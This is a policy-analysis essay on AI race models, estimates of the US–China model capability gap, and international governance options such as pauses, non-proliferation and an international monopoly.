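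These percentages are low because the technology in the example is so dangerous that a firm has little to lose by stopping. If the rate of disaster were 0.6 a year, a firm would need a trust of 13 percent to stop, even with instant detection. The reasoning suggests that a plan for stopping should depend on how quickly rivals can detect a stop, though the numbers should not guide policy. One side can more safely stop first if its rival can detect this within weeks, but when detection takes years, rivals have more reason to agree on a common date.

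### If a competitor can pause and start again

Fudenberg and Koh assume that stopping is permanent, on the grounds that teams and infrastructure may be too costly to rebuild. This fits a company that closes a project, but not one that pauses training for six months and keeps its staff and chips. If a rival can resume at any time, knowing that it has stopped is little help in predicting what it will be doing next month.

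Their later model, in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, lets firms slow down, pause and resume at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, and the technology is dangerous whenever the more advanced firm's capability is ahead of that research. If the firms pause while capability is ahead, the danger lasts until safety research catches up. They can avoid it by advancing only as fast as safety research does, and the threat of a race deters each of them from going faster.

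In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that has stopped wants its rival to learn this quickly, and it can help by inviting the rival to check. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a firm that is pacing itself needs to learn quickly if its rival has sped up, but a rival that is racing in secret will try to hide it.

Fudenberg and Koh also consider internal models, which a firm releases after a fixed delay. These models earn money and add to the danger before release, but become visible only when released. A firm can therefore secretly build a lead equal to the delay multiplied by the difference between full speed and the safe pace. Its rival can respond by racing too, but cannot undo that lead.

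The longest delay that still allows restraint depends on the danger. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 2, its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 1, the discount rate is 3, and the safe pace is half of full speed. The table applies their formula to these figures, assuming that the rate of disaster does not depend on how far capabilities are ahead of safety.

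| Rate of disaster when capabilities are ahead of safety | Longest delay that allows restraint | As a share of the average time to disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | None | None |
| 0.6 | 0.09 | 5% |
| 0.8 | 0.35 | 28% |
| 0.9 | 0.61 | 55% |
| 1 or more | Any | Any |

When the danger is moderate, even a short delay in noticing a breach is enough to end restraint, but when the danger is great, a firm keeps to the safe pace even if its rival would take a long time to notice. Quick detection does not guarantee restraint, because mutual racing is also an equilibrium however long the delay.

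Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal internal progress before release, for instance to outside evaluators working inside the company. This helps only if the rival learns what the evaluators find. It also assumes the rival will use the information to respond to a breach rather than to copy the new capability.

### A pause between unequal rivals

The firms in both of these models start out level, whereas *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) considers two countries that have agreed to pause, one of which is six months behind the other. If the laggard secretly resumes, it needs 12 months to catch up. Its progress slows as the gap closes because it has less left to learn from the leader. If the leader discovers the breach within those 12 months, it can resume before losing its lead.

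Whether the laggard cheats depends on its chance of being caught in time. In Gan's example, keeping the agreement is worth 2.5 to the laggard, cheating successfully is worth 3.2, and getting caught leads to an open race, which is worth 1.0. The laggard keeps the agreement if cheating carries at least a 32 percent chance of discovery in time, since 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 is about 2.5. At the start of the pause, this requires monitoring that would discover a breach within 31 months on average.

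The agreement gets harder to sustain even if both countries obey it. They keep acquiring computing power during the pause, so a country that cheats later can advance faster. After one year, the laggard would need only 8.6 months to catch up, and after two years only 5.7. By then, monitoring would have to take no more than 15 months on average to detect a breach. Gan assumes that better monitoring costs more, and that neither country will pay to bring that average below 18 months. The agreement therefore stops being sustainable after 18.9 months.

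That date depends on payoffs and costs that Gan chose for illustration. The example also counts a country as having lost once its rival overtakes it, even temporarily. If the laggard cheated from the first day of a three-year pause and the leader did nothing until the end, the leader would still be first to reach AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, so cheating would gain the laggard little unless it could use its temporary lead.

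Gan finds that rivals have less time to respond when they are more similar. A laggard with as much computing power as the leader could close the same six-month gap in 4.4 months instead of 12. The maximum workable detection lag therefore depends on how far apart the rivals are, and it shrinks as the pause goes on. A monitoring system that is fast enough when two countries sign an agreement may be too slow two years later.

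### When states would stop without watching each other

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, two states choose once and at the same time whether to pause or race, so neither can observe the other's choice and respond. Roussel and colleagues find that whether both states can pause depends on how harmful a catastrophe would be. They set the value of a safe victory at 1 and let the harm from a catastrophe be any number, including a much larger one.

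Suppose two states are equally capable, the loser gets nothing, and decisiveness is 10. If the harm is below 1.6, both race. If it is between 1.6 and 8.9, each pauses only if it expects the other to pause, which Roussel and colleagues call the world of Trust. Above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does. If decisiveness is 5, because nobody is sure what it takes to build superintelligence, these limits fall to 0.8 and 2.2.

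Technological uncertainty therefore reduces the need for detection. At the lower level of decisiveness, a state that considers a catastrophe three times as bad as a safe victory is good would pause even if it knew its rival was racing. At the higher level, the same state would want to know what its rival was doing before deciding whether to pause.

When the states are unequal, seeing whether a rival has stopped may not help. If decisiveness is 10, the leader is ahead by 0.2 and the harm is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses and the laggard races, an outcome Roussel and colleagues call Subversion. The laggard races because it has little chance of winning otherwise. The leader would still pause if it could see the laggard racing, because it would have a 62 percent chance of winning and would add no danger of its own.

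Roussel and colleagues leave out uncertainty about the size of the gap, but conjecture that it would make a pause easier to sustain. They base this on a model by Armstrong and colleagues, which only partly supports it, since private information is sometimes riskier than public information in that model.

### Whether a larger disaster deters

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, equally safe developers race however large the disaster would be. Suppose, for example, that deploying a system costs 1 and has an 80 percent chance of winning a prize of 2 and a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster that costs everyone 10. Deploying first is worth 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 10 − 1, or −1.4. A developer whose rival deploys first gets no prize but faces the same risk of disaster, which is worth −0.2 × 10, or −2. Each developer therefore prefers to deploy first, even though it expects a loss.

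If the disaster caused a loss of 100 instead of 10, the two values would be −19.4 and −20. Deploying would still be better by 0.6, because the expected loss from the disaster is the same whoever deploys.

The calculation leaves out the possibility that nobody deploys, which would be worth 0 to both. Deploying first is the best choice only for a developer that expects its rival to deploy if it doesn't. In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that stops can lead its rival to stop, which can end the danger, so a greater danger gives the firm more reason to stop. The models differ on deterrence mainly because they make different assumptions about whether one side's restraint can affect the other's.

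Detection also matters in *Strategic Preemption*. If reliable monitoring showed that the rival could not deploy for a long time, a developer could delay deployment to work on safety. But monitoring could also lead a laggard to release its own unsafe system first if it saw that the leader was about to deploy, because it would lose everything by coming second. This last-minute rush does not occur in *Racing to Ruin* because the race has no end point. Firms earn more as their technology improves, and the firm that is behind still earns something.

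The result also depends on each developer believing that the two systems are equally safe. Suppose instead that each believes its own system has an 80 percent chance of being safe and its rival's only 70 percent. Letting the rival deploy first would then add 10 percentage points to the chance of disaster. Avoiding that added risk is worth 1 to each developer if a disaster would mean a loss of 10, and 10 if it would mean a loss of 100. A worse potential disaster therefore makes both race harder, although at least one of them must be wrong about whose system is safer. Detecting that the rival has stopped would remove this motive only while the rival stayed stopped, but evidence that its systems were equally safe would remove it even if the rival carried on.

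## How far apart the United States and China are, and how well anyone can tell

How long a laggard needs to catch up depends on how far behind it is, and published estimates of the gap between the United States and China vary widely. In May 2026 an American government agency put China's best model about eight months behind. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the lead was gone by mid-July, and in October a financial research firm estimated the American lead at 3 percent. The estimates differ partly because Chinese models improved over those months and partly because the estimators measured different things.

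### The eight-month estimate

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, tests AI models from both countries. In April 2026 it tested V4 Pro, the newest model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. CAISI (2026) found that it performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, which had come out eight months earlier.

CAISI used nine tests in five areas. It kept one, PortBench, unpublished, and only a few outsiders may have seen the questions in another, ARC-AGI-2, so developers are very unlikely to have trained their models on either. The table shows the percentage of tasks that DeepSeek's model and two American models solved.

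| Test | Area | OpenAI GPT-5.5 | Anthropic Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics | 100 | 92 | 97 |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 96 | 95 | 96 |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 99 | 94 | 96 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Natural sciences | 96 | 91 | 90 |
| FrontierScience | Natural sciences | 79 | 72 | 74 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software | 81 | 79 | 74 |
| PortBench (unpublished) | Software | 78 | 60 | 44 |
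| ARC-AGI-2 (unpublished) | Abstract reasoning | 79 | 63 | 46 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cybersecurity | 71 | 46 | 32 |

To combine the results, CAISI borrowed a method from school examinations called item response theory. It gives every model a capability and every question a difficulty, choosing the values that best fit the pattern of right and wrong answers. A model's chance of solving a question is then

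1/(1 + exp(−(capability − difficulty))).

CAISI gives equal weight to each of the five areas and to each test within an area. It converts capability to a scale on which an extra 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by about ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1260, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800. To compare the countries over time, CAISI fitted trend lines to each country's best models, using 16 tests and 35 models.

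DeepSeek's own published results made V4 look much stronger, about level with American models only two months old. CAISI repeated one of DeepSeek's tests, GPQA-Diamond, and got the same result, so there is no sign that DeepSeek misreported its scores. The disagreement comes from the choice of tests. DeepSeek's report left out the three tests at the bottom of the table, while CAISI had committed to its list before seeing any results.

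CAISI's result still depends on its choice of tests. Under its weighting, those three tests account for half of the result, and CAISI estimated the cybersecurity score from only a sample of the tasks. Someone who cared mainly about science and mathematics could reasonably rank V4 level with Opus 4.6. The statistical margin on V4's score is 28 points either way, or about half a month of American progress, so the choice of tests matters far more than chance variation in the answers. A single capability score also hides a recurring difference between subjects. In CAISI's (2025) tests, Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, solved 93 percent of one set of mathematics problems, compared with 92 percent for GPT-5, but 40 percent of one set of hacking tasks, compared with 74 percent for GPT-5.

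### How a few percent can be many months

Stanford University's 2026 AI Index concluded that the performance gap had "effectively closed". According to Business Today (2026), the index put the best American model 2.7 percent ahead in March, a month before CAISI tested V4.

Bloomberg Intelligence, which writes research for investors, put the gap at 9 percent in May 2026 and 6 percent in June. The average over the previous year was 10 to 15 percent, according to The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*. The 3 percent figure from October is also Bloomberg Intelligence's. *DeepSeek新模型V4.1 Flash发力* (2026), from the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), gives the numbers behind it. On a public ranking called LiveBench, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model scored 83.4, a difference of 2.3 points, or just under 3 percent of Anthropic's score. Only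 three of the top 15 models were Chinese.

Two models can be 3 percent apart in score and several months apart in progress. The research group Epoch AI uses item response theory to combine many tests into one index. On that index, Anthropic's Fable 5, released in June 2026, scores 160, and an early estimate for Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July, is 155.5. The 4.5-point gap is less than 3 percent of Fable 5's score. But Epoch AI finds that the best models have gained about 14 points a year since late 2024, so the gap equals almost four months of progress at that rate.

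The percentage means little because the index has no natural zero. If Epoch AI subtracted 100 from every score, the gap would become 7.5 percent but would still take almost four months to close.

LiveBench scores do have a natural zero, but percentages of correct answers can still mislead, because the gap between two models depends on how hard the tasks are. GPT-5.5 was 460 points ahead of DeepSeek V4 on CAISI's scale, which makes its odds of solving a given task about 14 times as high. If V4 has a 50 percent chance on a hard task, GPT-5.5 has a 93 percent chance. On an easy task where V4 has a 97 percent chance, GPT-5.5 has a 99.8 percent chance. A test of tasks that easy would show a gap of about 3 percentage points between two models that are eight months apart.

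Measuring the gap in months also has problems. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, with a range of 4 to 14. Its figure for 2026 compares open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed ones. This is a rough guide to the national gap because the best open-weight models are Chinese. Open-weight models have trailed by an average of four months, or 8 points, since January, but at 14 points a year, 8 points would take about seven months.

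Both figures can be right if American companies have recently made a large jump. A jump immediately widens the gap in points, but the gap in months grows only as time passes without a Chinese model catching up. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), therefore separates two questions: how long ago American models were at the current Chinese level, and how long Chinese models will take to reach the current American level. Most published estimates address the first question. The second matters more to someone deciding whether a lead is safe, and it requires a forecast.

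The newest comparison, from December 4, 2026, has the same ambiguity. According to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026), Kimi K3.1 Pro reached the level of an American model within 93 days on one index, but on another it was still 11 to 12 points behind the best closed models.

### Two surprises

In January 2025, DeepSeek's R1 became the first Chinese model to shock American investors. Gul (2026) recalls in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* that hardly anyone had heard of the company before then, and that American technology stocks lost about $1 trillion in value. Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University told China Daily (*China narrowing AI gap with US*, 2026) that China was two to three years behind before DeepSeek and has been only two to three months behind since.

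Epoch AI's scores indicate that people first exaggerated the gap, and that some then exaggerated how far R1 had closed it. The gap had never been more than 14 months since 2023, so estimates of two or three years were already wrong before R1 appeared. The scores do place R1 close to the frontier, between OpenAI's o1-mini, released four months before it, and the full version of o1, released one month before it. But the gap did not stay at two or three months. At the end of 2025 the best Chinese models scored about 145, slightly below OpenAI's o3, which had come out in April.

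By 2026 American officials and companies were reassured by estimates that the United States led China by 6 to 12 months. About a week before Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16, the research firm SemiAnalysis wrote that Chinese laboratories were "simply too compute poor to truly reach the frontier" (quoted in The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*). Fortune (2026) reported that analysts had not expected a Chinese model as powerful as Fable 5 until early 2027.

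Kimi K3 took first place in a public ranking for building web pages, ahead of Fable 5, and analysts began to speak of a gap of weeks. Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, more cautiously revised the gap from a debated 6 to 9 months to perhaps 3 to 5 months. The table shows scaling01's calculations for this one model, using either Epoch AI's index or one from Artificial Analysis, a testing company.

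| Method | Kimi K3's gap in months |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index, nearest American models | 1.2–1.6 |
| Artificial Analysis index, trend lines | 2.9 |
| Epoch AI index, nearest American models | 4.4–5.3 |
| Epoch AI index, trend lines | 6.1 |
| Epoch AI index, time for China to match Anthropic's Mythos Preview | 11 |

The first two rows are lower because more than half of the Artificial Analysis index is agent tasks and short programming problems, at which Kimi K3 is strong. It did much worse at difficult mathematics, where it was behind a seven-month-old American model. All of these are early estimates from a few days of testing, and the last depends on Chinese progress continuing at its past rate. Scaling01's 90 percent range for that row is about 9 to 14 months.

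CAISI has not published an estimate of how many months Kimi K3 lags behind American models, but it tested the model's hacking ability with Britain's AI Security Institute within a week of its release. Their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that in a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached step 28.5. In another test, the models had to turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's software into working attacks. The best American models gained full control in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none.

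The forecasters did better than the headlines implied. A gap of about five months is at the low end of Epoch AI's historical range. If China matches Mythos Preview in March 2027, as scaling01's trend line predicts, the analysts who expected a model of Fable 5's strength early that year will have been about right. They missed how unevenly a Chinese model could advance, reaching the frontier in some kinds of programming while staying well behind in mathematics and hacking.

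### What the tests leave out

All these estimates compare models that outsiders can test. Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview from February 24, 2026, six weeks before the company announced it, although scaling01 cautions that the February version may have differed from the one Anthropic later described. The public did not get a model of similar strength until Fable 5 was released on June 9. For three and a half months, comparisons of generally available models therefore left out a system that some Anthropic employees could already use.

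Chinese companies also use models before releasing them, so the true gap is not necessarily three and a half months larger. Only the difference between the two countries' delays changes the gap. If American companies hold a model back for three months and Chinese companies for one, a comparison of release dates understates the American lead by two months. Scaling01 guesses that longer safety testing in the United States adds about a month, and suspects that companies were also holding back their strongest models because the release rules were unclear. Nobody has published a similar estimate for DeepSeek or Moonshot.

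Developers can also tune their models to well-known tests, and DeepSeek V4's results are consistent with this. V4 beat Opus 4.6 by 2 points on FrontierScience, a published test, but lost by 16 and 17 points on the two unpublished ones. Both models had plenty of room to improve on FrontierScience, so difficulty alone cannot explain the contrast. The unpublished tests also require different skills, though, and V4 may be worse at them. To separate the two explanations, testers would need published and unpublished versions of the same kind of task.

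A company can make its model look better without any tuning by choosing which results to report. Moonshot published 35 results for Kimi K3. The model beat Opus 4.8 on 30 and Fable 5 on 12. The list included 12 tests of vision and 12 of agent tasks, but none of hacking, biology or chemistry.

Another factor is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic has accused Moonshot and other Chinese companies of distilling its models through millions of exchanges, and Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) reported in November that the practice was spreading. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation might help explain Kimi K3's uneven results. American companies block many requests for help with hacking, so a rival's model would learn less about hacking from their models' answers.

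It is unknown how much distillation contributes to Chinese progress. Chinese scores on the Artificial Analysis index have risen faster than American ones since the autumn of 2025, but repeating an advance is easier than making it first, and the index covers skills that are easy to train for. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) separates China's homegrown capability from what it derives from the United States through copied outputs, smuggled chips and espionage. A five-month lag is compatible with either being the larger share, but which one is larger matters a great deal for any plan to slow down. If most of the capability is derived, a leader that slowed down would also slow its pursuer, whereas if most is homegrown, the pursuer would catch up.

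Test scores also measure a single copy of a model, but a country with more chips can run more copies, and faster. After V4's release, the Council on Foreign Relations judged that DeepSeek lacked the computing power to serve many customers. Moonshot expects to go from 6 months between major releases to 12 or more if it loses all access to computing abroad, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). China's chip supply is also partly hidden. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, mentions trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion worth of chips through Malaysia.

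None of the general indexes measures military usefulness. The hacking tests come closest, but the simulated network had no defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, so it can already break into small, poorly protected networks on its own once it has a way in. An American model succeeds six or seven times out of ten, but that advantage would not matter for an operation against such targets. No public score covers what each country's armed forces have built from these models or trained separately in secret.

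### Who makes the estimates

CAISI works for a government that wants to stay ahead in AI. The president's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate Chinese models, and it describes itself as part of the effort to "secure and advance American leadership in AI". When CAISI published its first DeepSeek evaluation in September 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates". The government's interest in the results is a reason to check how CAISI selects and weights its tests. It is a weaker reason to doubt the scores, since anyone with V4's model weights can repeat the published tests.

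Others in the United States benefit from a small gap, and they use it to argue for opposite policies. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that Anthropic, which competes with the Chinese companies, says they are catching up through distillation and asks for tighter export controls. *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (Axios, 2026) reports that David Sacks, an AI investor who advises the White House, argued for light regulation by citing Kimi K3 as a warning that America could lose the race. In November, a joint congressional report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) combined both messages, finding that Chinese models perform near the frontier but that much of this progress is "apparent" because it rests on capabilities extracted from American models. It recommends penalties for such extraction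 and an American alternative to Chinese open-weight models.

Chinese companies want customers to believe that their cheaper models are nearly as good as American ones. China Daily, a state newspaper, repeated the 3 percent figure without mentioning that only three of LiveBench's top 15 models were Chinese. But it also quoted Yu Xiaohui, a former head of a Chinese government research academy, on Chinese models' weaknesses in demanding reasoning and tool use. His admission could be a bluff, but it agrees with what CAISI found in V4.

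Bloomberg Intelligence's readers want to know who will gain market share, so a small difference in everyday performance may be the right thing to measure for them. Epoch AI and scaling01 have less obvious stakes in the answer, and their estimates that Chinese models trail by four to seven months rest on a wider range of tests than LiveBench or a company's own list. Four to seven months is therefore the most reasonable range for released models in the second half of 2026, with a larger gap in hacking and a smaller one in some kinds of programming.

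### What each side knows

Private information best describes this situation, although each side can learn more about its rival from released AI systems than competitors know in the formal models. After British and American testers examined Kimi K3, they knew that China could build a system at least as capable, but they did not know what Moonshot was training next.

Knowledge of released models is close to public, especially for Chinese models, since anyone can download and study many of the best ones. But the two governments still lack common knowledge of the gap. They can read the same test results and reach different estimates of it, such as 3 percent or eight months, and neither knows whether the other thinks the race is close enough to justify cutting safety.

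## Which forms of governance need which information

Governments that disagree about how close a race is may fail to agree on how to end it. Suppose two states can either race or accept a joint limit on AI that removes the danger. If the race ends without disaster, it is worth 1 to the winner and 0.1 to the loser, but there is a 40 percent risk of a disaster, which is worth 0 to both. The limit is worth 1 in total, which the two states can divide however they like, for instance by letting one keep more computing power than the other.

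A state that expects to win with probability p values the race at

0.6 × (p + 0.1 × (1 − p)) = 0.06 + 0.54p,

and it refuses any share of the limit worth less than that.

| What the states believe | Expected chances of winning | Smallest shares they accept | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither can tell who will win | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.33 and 0.33 | Both accept an equal split |
| Both know that one is far ahead | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.55 and 0.11 | The leader refuses an equal split, but both accept 60:40 |
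| Each privately believes that it is ahead | 0.85 and 0.85 | 0.52 and 0.52 | No split satisfies both |

A capability gap that both states know about changes the terms of a deal but does not prevent one. If the states agree on their chances of winning, those chances add up to 1 and their demands add up to 0.66, which leaves 0.34 to share however far ahead the leader is. A deal becomes impossible only if the states' estimates of their own chances add up to more than about 1.63.

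The more dangerous the race seems, the more optimistic states can be about winning and still agree to a deal. If two equally confident states think the risk of disaster is 40 percent, they can agree as long as each puts its chance of winning at 81 percent or less. That limit falls to 58 percent if they think the risk is 20 percent, and to 51 percent if they think it is 10 percent, where almost any overconfidence would prevent a deal. Evidence about the danger can therefore help negotiators even if it doesn't show who is ahead.

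### Not knowing who will gain

The economists Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan argued that people agree on rules more easily behind a "veil of uncertainty", when they cannot tell whom the rules will favor. The political scientist Oran Young applied the idea to international agreements. *Political leadership and regime formation* (Young 1991) distinguishes this veil from Rawls's veil of ignorance. Governments behind a veil of uncertainty may know their present place, as the American and Chinese governments do, but cannot predict how an agreement will affect them over time.

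This argument favors long-lasting rules. Suppose a leader expects a 90 percent chance of winning a race that ends this year, but only a 70 percent chance of winning one that takes ten years, because the laggard might overtake it. The longer race is worth 0.44 to the leader, so it would accept an equal share of a ten-year limit but not of a one-year limit.

The argument is also a reason to agree early. Emery-Xu and colleagues, in their 2024 article on governance, expect limits on AI to be easiest to introduce before any country pulls far ahead or develops capabilities it wants to hide. Once a country has a large lead, its rivals may have nothing to offer that would persuade it to give that lead up. Leaders can also hold on to an advantage because they refuse to believe it will end. Before the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949, President Harry Truman insisted that it would never build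 one, although the physicist Robert Oppenheimer argued that it soon would.

### Optimism that a rival cannot check

In the third row of the table, uncertainty prevents a deal, even if both states reason correctly. Suppose, as in the 2013 race model, that capabilities are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, that each state knows only its own, and that the more capable state wins. A state with a capability of 0.85 is stronger than 85 percent of its possible rivals, so it expects to win 85 percent of the time. If its rival is just as strong, both expect this, and no split can satisfy them both.

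Only about 7 percent of pairs are strong enough for this to happen. But private information can do more damage than that figure suggests, because a state that is willing to sign reveals that it is not very strong. Suppose an equal split is the only offer and both states answer at the same time. A state that thought every rival would accept would refuse only if its own capability were above 0.81.

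Any rival that accepts must then have a capability below 0.81. A state with a capability of 0.7 would beat 86 percent of such rivals, and racing them would be worth 0.52, so it refuses as well. It can ignore the rivals that refuse, since they will race whatever it answers. The rivals that still accept are now even weaker, which gives slightly weaker states a reason to refuse, and this continues until nobody signs.

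Every state can accept the offer if the risk of disaster is at least 50 percent, because racing is then worth no more than 0.5 even to a state that is certain to win. Every state can also accept if decisiveness is low, with luck mattering so much that even the strongest state wins no more than 81 percent of its races.

The two arguments about uncertainty concern different unknowns. Optimism comes from private information about present capabilities, such as those of internal models, and disclosure can correct it. The veil comes from shared ignorance about the future, which disclosure does little to remove. Negotiators could therefore reduce optimism and keep the veil by revealing current capabilities and writing rules for the long term. But if disclosure shows that one side is far ahead, negotiators will probably need unequal terms, which a government may find hard to defend at home.

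### Designing agreements for what states do not know

States can also adapt an agreement to their uncertainty. Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal (2001), in *Rational Design*, summarized a project that tested predictions about this on eight case studies, which included treaties on prisoners of war and agreements on air travel. The predictions concerned three kinds of uncertainty:

- Preferences: if states do not know what others want, they restrict membership.
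- Behavior: if states cannot tell what others are doing, they centralize tasks such as collecting information.
- The state of the world: if states do not know how events or technology will develop, they centralize tasks, make the rules more flexible, and keep more control for themselves, for instance through vetoes.

An AI agreement would face all three kinds of uncertainty. Doubt about whether a rival would ever stop is uncertainty about preferences, and doubt about whether it has stopped is uncertainty about behavior. Nobody knows at what point AI becomes dangerous, which is uncertainty about the state of the world. The predictions therefore suggest a small membership, a common body that collects reports, and limits that members can revise as they learn more.

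Flexible rules also help when states cannot tell what happened. In war, it is often hard to establish who mistreated a prisoner and whether a government was responsible. If states retaliated for every apparent violation, mistakes could set off endless reprisals, so the treaties allow some flexibility. An AI agreement might need the same flexibility in case a state misreads a satellite image. But one of the case studies found that states prefer exact rules when each side's benefit depends on the other doing precisely what it promised, as it would in an agreement between close rivals to limit AI.

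Koremenos and colleagues report that the case studies tested the predictions about uncertainty 14 times and confirmed them 13 times, although their table lists 15 tests. The contributors wrote only about the predictions relevant to their cases, which weakens this support. Thompson (2010), in *Rational design in motion*, adds that such research has relied heavily on the resulting institutions as evidence. A flexible treaty in an uncertain field does not show that negotiators made it flexible because they were uncertain.

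Koremenos and colleagues also concede that they treated uncertainty as risk, in which states know the possible outcomes and can assign each a probability. They defend this partly by arguing that states rarely build large institutions before reaching a shared understanding of the problem. Negotiators on global warming spent the first years of talks reaching such an understanding. Governments that still disagree about whether AI could cause a catastrophe may also have to reach one before they can bargain over limits.

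Koremenos and colleagues predicted that states would keep membership small when members had strong reasons to cheat, in order to exclude cheaters. This prediction, which did not concern uncertainty, failed in all three cases that tested it. An agreement that excludes Germany, for example, does not help the Dutch if German factories pollute a river that flows into the Netherlands. Similarly, an AI agreement among the United States and its allies could restrain its members but not China.

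### Professional norms and national standards

Emery-Xu and colleagues base their case for and against each regime largely on whether competitors gain by breaking the rules. A standard needs little enforcement if everyone mainly wants to follow the same one, but if each competitor gains by cutting safety while the others obey, somebody has to reward compliance or punish violations.

Professional norms require the least information about rivals, because researchers only need to see what their colleagues publish and build. Experts can also agree on rules faster than governments. At Asilomar, biologists who had paused their recombinant DNA work agreed on safety measures for resuming it. More recently, thousands of Google employees protested a Pentagon project that could have improved drone strike targeting, and the company let it lapse.

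But disapproval from colleagues cannot restrain people who expect larger rewards elsewhere. The Asilomar approach did not prevent a scientist from editing babies' genes, and a later Asilomar conference on AI produced principles but no concrete measures. Emery-Xu and colleagues also expect national loyalty to outweigh professional loyalty when tensions are high. For example, many of the workers who marched for peace in Vienna on May 1, 1914 marched for war against Serbia three months later.

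Under national standards, experts can still write most of the rules. For example, American and European central bankers worked out common rules for the capital that banks must hold. Since few countries develop advanced AI, a small group of them could start writing common rules for it. Each government needs to observe only the firms on its own territory, and it can inspect and fine them.

National standards slow only the countries that adopt them. A government that restricts its own firms must either know that its rival is doing the same or accept the loss of speed. Emery-Xu and colleagues compare restrictions outside a worldwide framework to hoping that unilateral disarmament will bring peace. Governments also exempt their own security work. Some laws against biological and chemical weapons, for example, allow defensive research for the state. A rival would therefore learn little about a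 country's military AI from the standards for that country's companies.

### Non-proliferation with norms of use

Emery-Xu and colleagues consider non-proliferation the most feasible international regime because it is the only one with a strong precedent for a technology of great military value. Their version for AI, which they call NPT+ after the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, adds norms for how the few major powers that have the technology use it. It also compensates everyone else, for example with access to AI services.

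Keeping a capability from spreading to more countries requires less information than limiting the major powers. Officials can track chips that cross a border without learning how data centers use them. States also have less reason to cheat, since the tenth country to acquire a weapon changes the balance of power much less than the first. A regime can also begin without a treaty. The United States acted alone when it imposed controls on chip exports, and 42 states coordinate their arms exports through the informal Wassenaar Arrangement.

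Such regimes tend to weaken, because countries outside them want the technology and companies inside them want to sell it. After the Cold War, the Wassenaar Arrangement replaced a stricter system of Western export controls. Major powers may also overlook violations by their friends, and no agency can easily compel them to act. As *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) explains, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can inspect sites and report violations, but only the United Nations Security Council can respond with sanctions or force. The United States and China can each veto such a response.

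NPT+ would also let the main race continue, because the United States and China would both be members and neither would have to slow down. Emery-Xu and colleagues think non-proliferation would be enough only if the incentive to take risks eventually levels off. This happened with nuclear weapons once each superpower could retaliate after any attack, because more warheads then added little advantage. If a more powerful AI system always offers a further advantage, the members will keep taking risks to build it.

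A regime that restricts access to computing power without cutting it off could increase the danger. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that a state with less computing power may take more risks to compensate, much as weak competitors do in the race models. Officials who overestimate how well their export controls work could face a lagging rival that is both closer than they think and more reckless.

Limits on the major powers' own development would address the race between them, but would require inspection that no major power has accepted for a technology it could not replace. Emery-Xu and colleagues also object that, even with perfect inspection, a cap keeps competitors close together. If the cap failed, several evenly matched rivals would be on the verge of the next advance, which in the models is the most dangerous position in a decisive race when capabilities are public.

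### An international monopoly

Governments could replace the competitors with a single international project instead of limiting them. The Acheson–Lilienthal Report, written in 1946 by a committee advising the American government, proposed this for nuclear technology. The committee concluded unanimously that inspection alone could not provide security while nations remained rivals. It also expected endless disputes over which nuclear work was acceptable. If an international body had the sole right to mine uranium and run the important plants, anyone else doing either would clearly be breaking the rules.

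The same reasoning could apply to AI. Under a limit on dangerous training, inspectors have to find out what each large data center is being used for. Under a monopoly, they only have to check that nobody else has enough advanced chips to compete. A large lead might also discourage competitors, but only if they can see it. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that if major actors such as the United States and the European Union pooled their resources, even other great powers might see no hope of catching up.

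The nuclear plan failed, but *International control of powerful technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) finds that radical schemes for international control can win broad support when a technology threatens human existence. Emery-Xu and colleagues worry more about who would control the monopoly. A state that captured it could exclude everyone else from its benefits, which poorer countries would have good reason to fear. A monopoly on the most advanced AI would also not be enough if weaker systems could help someone build a biological weapon.

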